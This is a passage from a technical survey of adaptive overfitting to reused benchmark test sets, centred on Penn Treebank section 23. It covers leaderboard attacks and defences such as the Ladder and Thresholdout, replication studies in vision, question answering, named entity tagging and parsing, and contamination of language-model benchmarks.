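1. Generate k random lists of answers and submit them all.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50 percent, about half of them.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the resulting list.

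Here is a small example with five items and three kept lists.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| List A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| List B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| List C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

On a larger test set, each kept list is right on an item with a probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n, because only the luckier half remain. The majority vote combines this small advantage across about k/2 lists, so it is right on an item with a probability of about Φ(0.56 √(k/n)). Its score therefore exceeds 50 percent by an amount that grows with √(k/n). The next table gives expected scores for k = 1,000.

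| Test items | Best single list | Majority vote | Upper limit for 1,000 fixed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.3% | 64.2% | 54.7% |
| 50,000 | 50.7% | 53.2% | 51.0% |

The winner's curse explains the score of the best single list, which stays within the limit. The majority vote scores above the limit because the researcher chose the lists in it by their scores on the same test items.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public scores. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only about 50 percent on the other 8,000. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time. Blum and Hardt concluded that rounding this fine gives no protection on test sets of fewer than ten billion items.

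Parsing researchers don't submit random trees, but Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles the common practice of training many models and combining the ones that score well. If a team chose an ensemble's members by their scores on section 23, the ensemble's score on that section would have the same kind of bias.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their Ladder mechanism keeps track of the lowest error rate so far and works as follows.

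1. The organizer chooses a step size η.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organizer computes its error rate on the test set.
3. If that rate is lower than the published best by more than η, the organizer publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the organizer publishes the old best again.

An error rate can fall by η only about 1/η times, so the feedback from the Ladder has a short description: a list of the rounds with an improvement and the new value at each. This limits the number of possible histories. Since a given researcher's next model depends only on the history so far, it also limits the number of models that could ever arise. The union bound then applies to all of them at once, including those that nobody ends up submitting. After k submissions the result is

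P( |published best − lowest true error| > ε + η ) ≤ exp( −2nε² + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1 )

With a well-chosen step size, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can do better than order √(log k/n), even for models fixed in advance.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For 50,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of η gives a margin of about 9.5 points. But a million submissions would raise the margin to only about 11 points, whereas the attack on ordinary scores raises the score with every submission until it approaches 100 percent.

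Blum and Hardt also designed a version without a fixed step size, which publishes a new score only if the submission beats the best one by more than one standard error of the paired difference. When they ran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality through it, the rankings hardly changed. A leaderboard that used this rule would not show many of the gains on the Penn Treebank. In the earlier example of two parsers that differ on 600 sentences, one standard error was 0.053 points of F1, so the leaderboard would not publish a lead of 0.02.

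### The reusable holdout

The Ladder withholds the score of any submission that does not set a record, and researchers often want that score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers every question until a budget runs out. The researcher can use the training data freely but can access the held-out data only through the algorithm.

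1. The researcher asks for a quantity such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training value.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value plus noise and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

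The method of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. If no single test item can noticeably change the answers, a researcher cannot use them to fit individual items. The number of test items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and at most in proportion to the budget.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy, Thresholdout, on artificial data with 10,000 attributes, all unrelated to a yes-or-no label. The training and held-out sets had 10,000 examples each. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. Reusing the held-out set in the ordinary way gave a reported accuracy of over 63 percent, although the true accuracy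 was 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 attributes were related to the label.

The experiment used a threshold of 4 points and less noise than the proof requires. As stated, the theorem requires about 170 million held-out items for the answers to 1,000 questions to be accurate to within one point, even with a budget of one.

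Thresholdout also works poorly for neural parsers, because almost every question about a parser that fits its training sentences closely would use up budget. The theorem allows other estimates in place of the training value, so an organizer could use the score on section 22. But with a 4-point threshold, Thresholdout would return the section 22 score for nearly every parser. The organizer could then use section 23 to detect serious overfitting, but not to rank the leading parsers.

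### Why ordinary research may do less harm

Researchers who built new versions of popular image test sets found that models that scored higher on the old set usually scored higher on the new one too. In ordinary research, then, repeated use of a test set appears to mislead much less than it could in the worst case. Theorists have offered several explanations.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a model is well above the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. This describes parsing poorly, because parsing papers report gains of a few hundredths of a point and also print the test scores of unsuccessful variants. Later researchers get far more feedback from Dozat and Manning's table of section 23 scores for 14 variants than they would from the Ladder.

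Mania and colleagues emphasize that models make similar errors. Like the hidden variants on a leaderboard, similar models tend to score too high or too low together, so a thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a misleading score. Among the 66 ImageNet classifiers they studied, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images on average, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. At that level of similarity, researchers can evaluate about four times as many models on a test set with the same margin of error.

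Quadrupling the number of models from 1,000 to 4,000 widens the margin in Hoeffding's formula by only about 6 percent. The calculation also applies only to models fixed in advance. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, the number of models rises to about 100 million. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models do not exactly satisfy this assumption, but argue that the violation probably makes the true number larger. A count of this size matters for adaptive research, where the bound has to cover every model that any sequence of scores could have led to.

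Having many possible answers may also limit overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) recounts a 2019 result by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt that attacks on a reused test set gain less when there are many classes. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are two classes, but rules out only one option if a word has 23 possible heads. Parsing should benefit, though perhaps not much, because grammar leaves only a few plausible heads for most words.

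A fourth explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. If b bits are enough to specify a model to someone who has never seen the test results, there are at most 2ᵇ such models, and the union bound gives

ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Describing a choice among 1,000 models takes about 10 bits, which gives the same margins as in the first table. A description of 100 bits gives margins of 2.7 points for 50,000 items and 12.3 points for 2,400. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed estimating overfitting this way, by imagining a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have come from the test set. Such a referee is hard to find in parsing, because any expert has read papers that report scores on section 23.

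### Compressing the work of research agents

A language model agent can start each run with no memory of the previous one, which makes the idea easier to test. In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues reported an experiment with agents based on Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent tried to improve a machine learning system, guided by scores on a validation set. A second agent compressed the resulting strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, given only the note and the training data, tried to match the explorer's result.

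The eight tasks included image classification, language modeling and predicting income from census data. The third agent came within 5 percent of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had improved on its best score. With an empty note, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the note contained useful information.

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, or one bit per submission. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on held-out data as an explorer that saw full scores. One-bit feedback also allows a formal guarantee on the difference between validation and held-out accuracy. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, about 14 million feedback histories could lead to the seventh improvement, and the guaranteed margin is 4.7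 points. The actual differences on five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

To test whether the method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation data and told them to maximize the score. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. The third agent, now with 128-token notes, failed to reproduce all 38 of those results and 6 of the other 64.

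These results support the explanation for large gains but provide little evidence about small ones. A tolerance of 5 percent is 4.7 points for a model with 94 percent accuracy, so an advantage of a tenth of a point could be lost in the compression unnoticed. The formal bound for a 32-token note is also very loose, at about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items.

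The agents' background knowledge also complicates the result. On CIFAR-10, a popular image dataset, the validation and held-out sets were two halves of the standard test set. If years of published research had overfit to that test set, the agents could have learned the overfit designs from the literature, and both halves would have shown the same inflated scores. The experiment therefore tests for overfitting by one agent during one project, not for the field-wide overfitting that is the concern with the Penn Treebank.

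### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder protects a leaderboard with one ranking. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that score each model on d criteria and let users choose the weights. After each submission, the leaderboard must accurately estimate the best score so far under any weighting a user requests.

Most submissions to a leaderboard with one ranking set no record and reveal little, but when there are several rankings that weight the criteria differently, a submission that is mediocre overall can still be the best in one of them. In one of Allouah and Duchi's examples, three models submitted in turn have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. The second model beats the first when both criteria count equally, and the third beats both when only the second criterion counts. Each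 model sets a record, so the leaderboard releases new information every time.

The more criteria there are, the longer such a sequence of records can be. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi proved that, for a fixed level of accuracy, the worst-case test set size for k adaptive submissions depends on d as follows:

- If d stays fixed as k grows, the size needed is of order log k, as for models fixed in advance.
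- If d is at least a constant times log k, the size needed is of order √k.

Between these cases, the test set size needed to handle adaptivity grows exponentially with d. A size of order √k is still needed if the leaderboard reports only an approximately best model and publishes no scores. The best noise-adding methods generally need the same order of test set size to answer k adaptive questions accurately. The result depends on letting users combine criteria freely. If they can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the required size reaches order √k only when d is of order k.

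Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language model benchmarks, using archived answers. They picked two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of "routers", which assign each question at random to one of the two models. They submitted the routers, kept those that did well according to the published feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. As in Blum and Hardt's attack, only this last submission depended on earlier results.

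They compared two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback publishes a router's overall score only if it sets a record. Multi-criteria feedback publishes a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every one and better on at least one. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner, meaning a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

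| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | False winners, multi-criteria feedback | False winners, single-score feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100.0% | 61.2% |

HELM Lite is the clearest example of how the extra feedback helps the attacker. With single-score feedback, almost no random router set a record, so the attacker had nothing to combine. With multi-criteria feedback, the leaderboard published the scores of about 13,000 routers per trial.

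These rates come from deliberate attacks and do not estimate how often real leaderboards have the wrong leader. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others, nearly all of them random mixtures of the same two models. Developers normally submit far fewer systems and try to make each one better. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes this problem.

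When the leaderboard published a result only if a router on HELM Capabilities improved by more than half a point, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4 percent under single-score feedback but only to 66.8 percent under multi-criteria feedback. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation when a leaderboard has one ranking, but suggests that the explanation is less reliable when there are many.

A parsing paper that reports UAS and LAS on section 23 has only two criteria, so its worst case is close to that of a single ranking. The CoNLL competitions scored parsers on more than 80 treebanks. If researchers kept reusing those test sets and chose their own mix of languages each time, the number of criteria could be large enough for the √k worst case to apply.

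## How scores hold up on new test data

The theory describes how badly a reused test set could mislead in the worst case. To find out what happens in practice, researchers collect new test data, run existing models on it and compare the new scores with the old ones.

A lower score on new data is not proof of overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the drop into three parts:

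old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

A is the model's true accuracy on data from the old test set's source, and B is its true accuracy on data from the new test set's source. Adaptive overfitting raises the old score above A. A change in the data, such as harder sentences, makes B differ from A. The difference between B and the new score is sampling error.

Suppose a parser scores 96.0 on the old test set and 94.2 on the new one, and its expected scores are 95.5 on the old kind of text and 94.0 on the new kind. The old score was then 0.5 points too high, and the change in text lowered the expected score by 1.5 points. The new sample was slightly easier for the parser than average, which raised its score by 0.2 points, so the total drop is 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.8 points.

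Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, also raises the old score above A, but only for models trained on those items. Nobody can observe A or B directly, so researchers look for patterns across many models.

| Cause of the drop | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Newer, higher-scoring models drop more, so gains on the old test set shrink on the new one |
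| A change in the data | Models with similar old scores drop by similar amounts, and the ranking mostly survives |
| Contamination | Particular models or model families fall below the general trend |

Researchers often summarize the comparison by fitting a line to new scores against old ones and reporting its slope. A slope below 1 means that a one-point gain on the old test set corresponds to a gain of less than one point on the new one. However, Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reusing the old test set had inflated every model's score equally, the result would look like the effect of a change in the data.

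### New photographs and hidden Kaggle scores

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), using the original image sources and labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The fitted lines, in percentage points, were

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

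ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, whereas growing overfitting would push them below 1. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent on the new test data, while a much older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent.

Models near 100 percent have few points to lose, though, so a harder test set can produce a steep slope by itself. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this effect. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

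accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Raising μ without changing σ lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier. It fell by 0.45 for both CIFAR-10 models above, which is consistent with the new test set being harder for all models and shows no sign that newer models had overfit more. On ImageNet, it fell by 0.36 for the model that scored best on the old test set and by 0.31 for AlexNet, a much older model, so there may have been a little overfitting.

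Small choices in labeling can explain much of the drop. The researchers asked online workers which images belonged to a class and recorded the share of workers who selected each one. When they chose new images whose shares matched those of the original images, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they chose the most frequently selected images instead, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

The matching was also imperfect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the selection shares again and corrected for statistical bias in the matching. After the correction, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop they studied remained unexplained. Overfitting could account for some of that remainder, as could other differences between the images.

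Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching new test data to old, because the organizers usually divide one test set at random. They show contestants their scores on the public part and use the private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

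In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences. One had not split its data randomly, three had a public or private part of only 90 to 209 items, and one had data from only seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions in the four most popular accuracy competitions. Public scores were about a point too high in one and about a point too low in another. Differences too large to be due to chance were more common among these top submissions than among contestants' first attempts, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against it.

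An effect of up to one point is small for most competitions, but one point is ten times the gap between many leading parsers. Section 23 has only 2,416 sentences, and researchers have used it for decades, far longer than any Kaggle competition lasts.

### Reading comprehension

SQuAD tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for the original version of SQuAD, one from Wikipedia and three from other sources. They ran more than 100 leaderboard models on the new sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

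| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models (F1) | Drop for human readers (F1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, because scores on the new Wikipedia questions closely followed scores on the old ones. But the slope of 0.92 is in the direction we would expect from overfitting. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while a much weaker one lost 0.7. The best argument against overfitting here is that human readers also lost 2.7 points, although years of leaderboard results had not shaped their answers. The new questions or reference answers may have made very high scores harder to reach.

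Small score differences in these results do not reliably show which model is better. XLNet led a variant called XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on the old test set and by 0.1 on the new Wikipedia questions, where each score had a margin of error of about half a point. On Amazon reviews, however, XLNet-123 led by 4 points.

SQuAD's test answers were also secret, unlike the trees in section 23. Its development set is more comparable to section 23, since anyone could download the answers. Development scores still matched test scores closely, with a slope of 0.97, except for three models that fell well off the line and whose developers had trained them on the development set.

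### Name taggers on the news of 2020

The English CoNLL-2003 data for named entity recognition come from Reuters articles from 1996 and 1997. For *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) annotated Reuters articles from December 2020 in the same style. They trained more than 20 taggers on the CoNLL-2003 training data, with five seeds each, and tested them on the old and new articles.

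Several models kept or slightly improved their scores, while others dropped sharply. Liu and Ritter also split the old articles into new training, development and test sets and retrained the taggers. If a tagger's design had overfit the original test set, its score should have fallen on the new split too. The table gives changes as percentages of the original F1.

| Tagger | News from 2020 | New split of the old news |
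|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues | −20.25% | +2.53% |
| Ma and Hovy | −6.52% | +2.95% |
| Flair | −5.57% | +0.76% |
| BERT-Large | −2.01% | +0.47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | +0.64% | +0.38% |
| LUKE-Large | +1.10% | +1.87% |

The more likely cause of the drops is the age of the text used for pretraining. When Liu and Ritter pretrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of older news, its F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.08 to 90.79. Its F1 on the old test set fell only slightly, from 92.36 to 92.11.

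The fitted slope of 2.729 does not rule out adaptive overfitting, although Liu and Ritter take it as evidence that there was none. Newer taggers generally score higher on the old test set and also use more recent pretraining text, which helps them on news from 2020. That advantage could produce a steep slope even if some of their gains on the old test set came from overfitting.

The new split is better evidence because it keeps the time period constant, but it is only one split and may have been easier than the original. Its results rule out a large drop in score for most of these taggers, but the original scores could still be inflated by a few tenths of a point.

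The ranking was also less stable than on photographs. The large T5 model, a pretrained language model, rose 11 places on the 2020 news, and the tagger Stanza fell 8. Someone who used the old leaderboard to choose a tagger for current news could therefore have chosen badly, even without adaptive overfitting.

### Parsers outside the *Wall Street Journal*

Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, trained parsers on the *Journal* and tested them on section 23, the Brown corpus, the English Web Treebank and Genia (biomedical text). Berkeley and BLLIP are older, non-neural parsers. Scores for the neural parsers are averages over five training runs.

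| Parser | Section 23 | Brown | English Web | Genia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 90.06 | 84.64 | 77.38 | 79.11 |
| BLLIP | 91.48 | 85.89 | 79.91 | 79.63 |
| In-Order (neural) | 91.47 | 85.60 | 79.07 | 80.31 |
| Chart (neural) | 93.27 | 88.04 | 82.22 | 82.68 |
| Chart with BERT | 95.64 | 93.10 | 88.72 | 87.54 |
| In-Order with BERT | 95.71 | 93.54 | 89.27 | 87.75 |

Large gains on section 23 also appeared on the other treebanks. The Chart parser beat the Berkeley parser by 3.2 points on section 23 and by 3.4 to 4.8 points on the others. If the gain had come mainly from fitting the sentences of section 23, it should have been much smaller elsewhere.

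The Chart parser made 32 percent fewer errors than the Berkeley parser on section 23, but only 17 to 22 percent fewer on the other treebanks. Since it still made fewer errors on every treebank, Fried and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that improvements on the *Journal* have come partly at the expense of generalization.

Either overfitting to section 23 or better learning of newspaper style from the training sections could explain why the relative improvement was largest on section 23. Better learning of newspaper style would be a real advantage on new *Journal* articles. The training and test sections are very similar. *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* (2021) compared how often short patterns of tree structure occur in each and found a correlation close to 1. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

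Adding BERT gave a more even improvement. It removed 35 percent of the Chart parser's errors on section 23 and 28 to 42 percent elsewhere.

Later parsers have also improved on unfamiliar text, so progress in parsing is more than a better fit to section 23. The parser in *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* beat its baseline by an average of 2.97 points on six test sets from other kinds of text. The one in *Fast Rule-Based Decoding* (2022) gained an average of 1.41 points on dialogue, forum posts, legal text, literature and reviews.

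Small gaps between parsers on section 23 are poor predictors of the gaps on other text. BLLIP and In-Order were 0.01 points apart on section 23, but BLLIP led by 0.84 points on web text and In-Order led by 0.68 on Genia. The two parsers that use BERT differed by only 0.07 points on section 23, but In-Order led by 0.2 to 0.6 points on each of the other treebanks.

These results don't measure how much reuse has inflated scores on section 23, because none of the new test sets contains *Journal* articles. No one seems to have published a direct replication, which would need unused articles from the same newspaper and period, annotated under the same guidelines. The closest evidence comes from Gorman and Bedrick, who evaluated part-of-speech taggers on random splits. One tagger's lead on the standard test set nearly disappeared on other sentences from the same newspaper.

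Sections 0, 1 and 24 of the Penn Treebank lie outside the standard parsing split and could partially substitute for new test data, although some researchers have tuned parsers on them. Researchers could score old and new parsers on those sections and check whether the newer parsers show a larger drop from their section 23 scores.

Even a perfect replication would have trouble detecting a tiny amount of overfitting. In the earlier example of two parsers that differ by one bracket in each of 600 sentences, the lead has a standard error of 0.053 points. The difference between the leads on two test sets of that size has a standard error of 0.075 points. Overfitting would have to inflate the lead by about 0.2 points for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and that is ten times the gap between the top two parsers on NLP-progress.

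### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Replications show the combined effect of years of mixed research habits. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026) measured one of those habits directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models across five benchmarks, with eight network architectures on each, and repeated the procedure 30 times for every architecture.

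1. Draw a training set from the labeled data at random with replacement, and divide the items never drawn evenly into a validation set and a test set.
2. Train 30 models, each with randomly chosen hyperparameters and a random seed.
3. Select the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two selected models.

Both selections use the same 30 models, so the difference in step 4 comes only from choosing on the test set and is never below zero. The table shows the range of average gains across the eight architectures. The second-to-last column gives the number of architectures that overtook a rival when only that architecture was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on the validation set. The last column gives the number when all were tuned on the test set.

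| Benchmark | Test items | Average gain (points) | Overtook a rival, one test-tuned | Overtook a rival, all test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D, simplified digits | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE, entailment | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 | 1 |

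Tuning on the test set inflated the average score of all 40 models. When only one model at a time had this advantage, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. When every model had it, the gains mostly canceled out and only two did. Those two had trailed their rivals by less than a third of a point, and the leader never changed.

Much of the difference between benchmarks comes from test set size. At 70 percent accuracy, a score on RTE's 509 items has a standard error of 2.0 points. At 94 percent on CIFAR-10's 11,040 items, the standard error is 0.23 points. Because RTE scores are noisier, the winner's curse can inflate them much more. The two selection methods also chose the same model in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, so those runs showed no gain.

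The gains from selecting models on the test set did not carry over to new data. On the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues collected, models selected on the validation set averaged 86.16 percent, and models selected on the test set averaged 86.12 percent.

Fregonara and colleagues emphasize that for 35 of the 40 models the average gain was smaller than one standard deviation between runs. This comparison understates the problem, because averaging over more runs reduces random variation but not bias. A bias of 0.1 points would be enough to decide many comparisons between parsers.

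The stability of the rankings also depends on averaging over 30 runs. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set reversed an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairwise comparisons, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary variation between runs reversed 2.5 to 7.2 of them. A ranking based on one data split and one round of tuning is therefore less stable than the two overtakes suggest.

The experiment is a mild version of what happens on a popular leaderboard. Random search chooses settings without using earlier scores, whereas researchers use each result to decide what to try next. The experiment also tried 30 settings for every model, but developers usually tune a new system more than its baseline, which is closer to the unfair comparison in which 18 models overtook a rival.

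The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusions. The three language tasks are small, so the inflation is larger than one would expect on a big test set. On CIFAR-10, the architectures' scores were so far apart that even the unfair comparison changed the rank of only one, so their stable ranking is weak evidence that closely matched systems would also keep their order.

For parsing, the results suggest that if everyone tuned equally on section 23, a table of scores could still correctly rank parsers whose performance clearly differs. They do not justify comparing a parser tuned on section 23 with one tuned on section 22. Fregonara and colleagues ask researchers who tune on the test set to say so, though they do not recommend the practice.

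### Test questions in the training data

Developers train large language models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists possible sources of contamination, including the benchmark's own files, blog posts that explain its solutions, and practice questions that resemble it. Some developers may also add test items to the training data deliberately. Removing exact copies does not eliminate contamination, because a reworded question can reveal the same answer.

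An early way to measure benchmark overfitting was to write a new test of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems modeled on GSM8K, without help from language models, and called the new set GSM1k.

The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on text from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

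Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 percent lower. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Contamination would produce this pattern, whereas a harder test should have lowered the scores of all models of similar ability. For a single model at 80 percent accuracy, though, a drop of less than about 3 points could be sampling error.

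Zhang and colleagues then measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned the text higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorized problems probably explain only part of the gap. A model whose score dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 percent but solved more than half of them.

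The leading models may also have seen GSM8K, so a small drop in score does not prove that their training data were clean. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues think its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. They suspect that the leading models could solve such problems with or without having seen them.

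*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (September 2026) examined how contamination affects rankings by comparing 47 public models on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. To check whether this method detects contamination correctly, the study also used 74 models that researchers had trained under known conditions, such as on the original test set, on a paraphrased version of it, or only on legitimate training data.

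The analysis separates inflation that all models share from inflation that favors particular models. Only the second kind can change a ranking. Among the 47 public models, most of the inflation was shared, so scores were too high but the order rarely changed. But testing with paraphrases probably misses some contamination. A model that memorized the solution to a question may also answer the paraphrase from memory, and its scores on the original and the paraphrase would then be equally inflated.

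Newer models can differ much more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few items from a benchmark, let it continue the text, and checked whether it wrote out other items from the same test set.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 85 percent of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, with their answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9 percent and zero. If these two models were compared on HumanEval, contamination could easily decide which one ranked first. The finding that rankings rarely change describes a typical pair among 47 earlier models, so it can't be relied on when only one of the two models has memorized nearly the whole test.

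*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an adjusted score that counts every reproduced item as wrong but keeps it in the total. Because 96 percent of HumanEval was reproduced, the adjusted score cannot exceed 4 percent, even if the model could have solved most of the problems without having seen them. The adjusted score is therefore a cautious lower estimate, while the ordinary score is probably too high. Only testing on problems written after the model's training can show where its real ability lies between the two.
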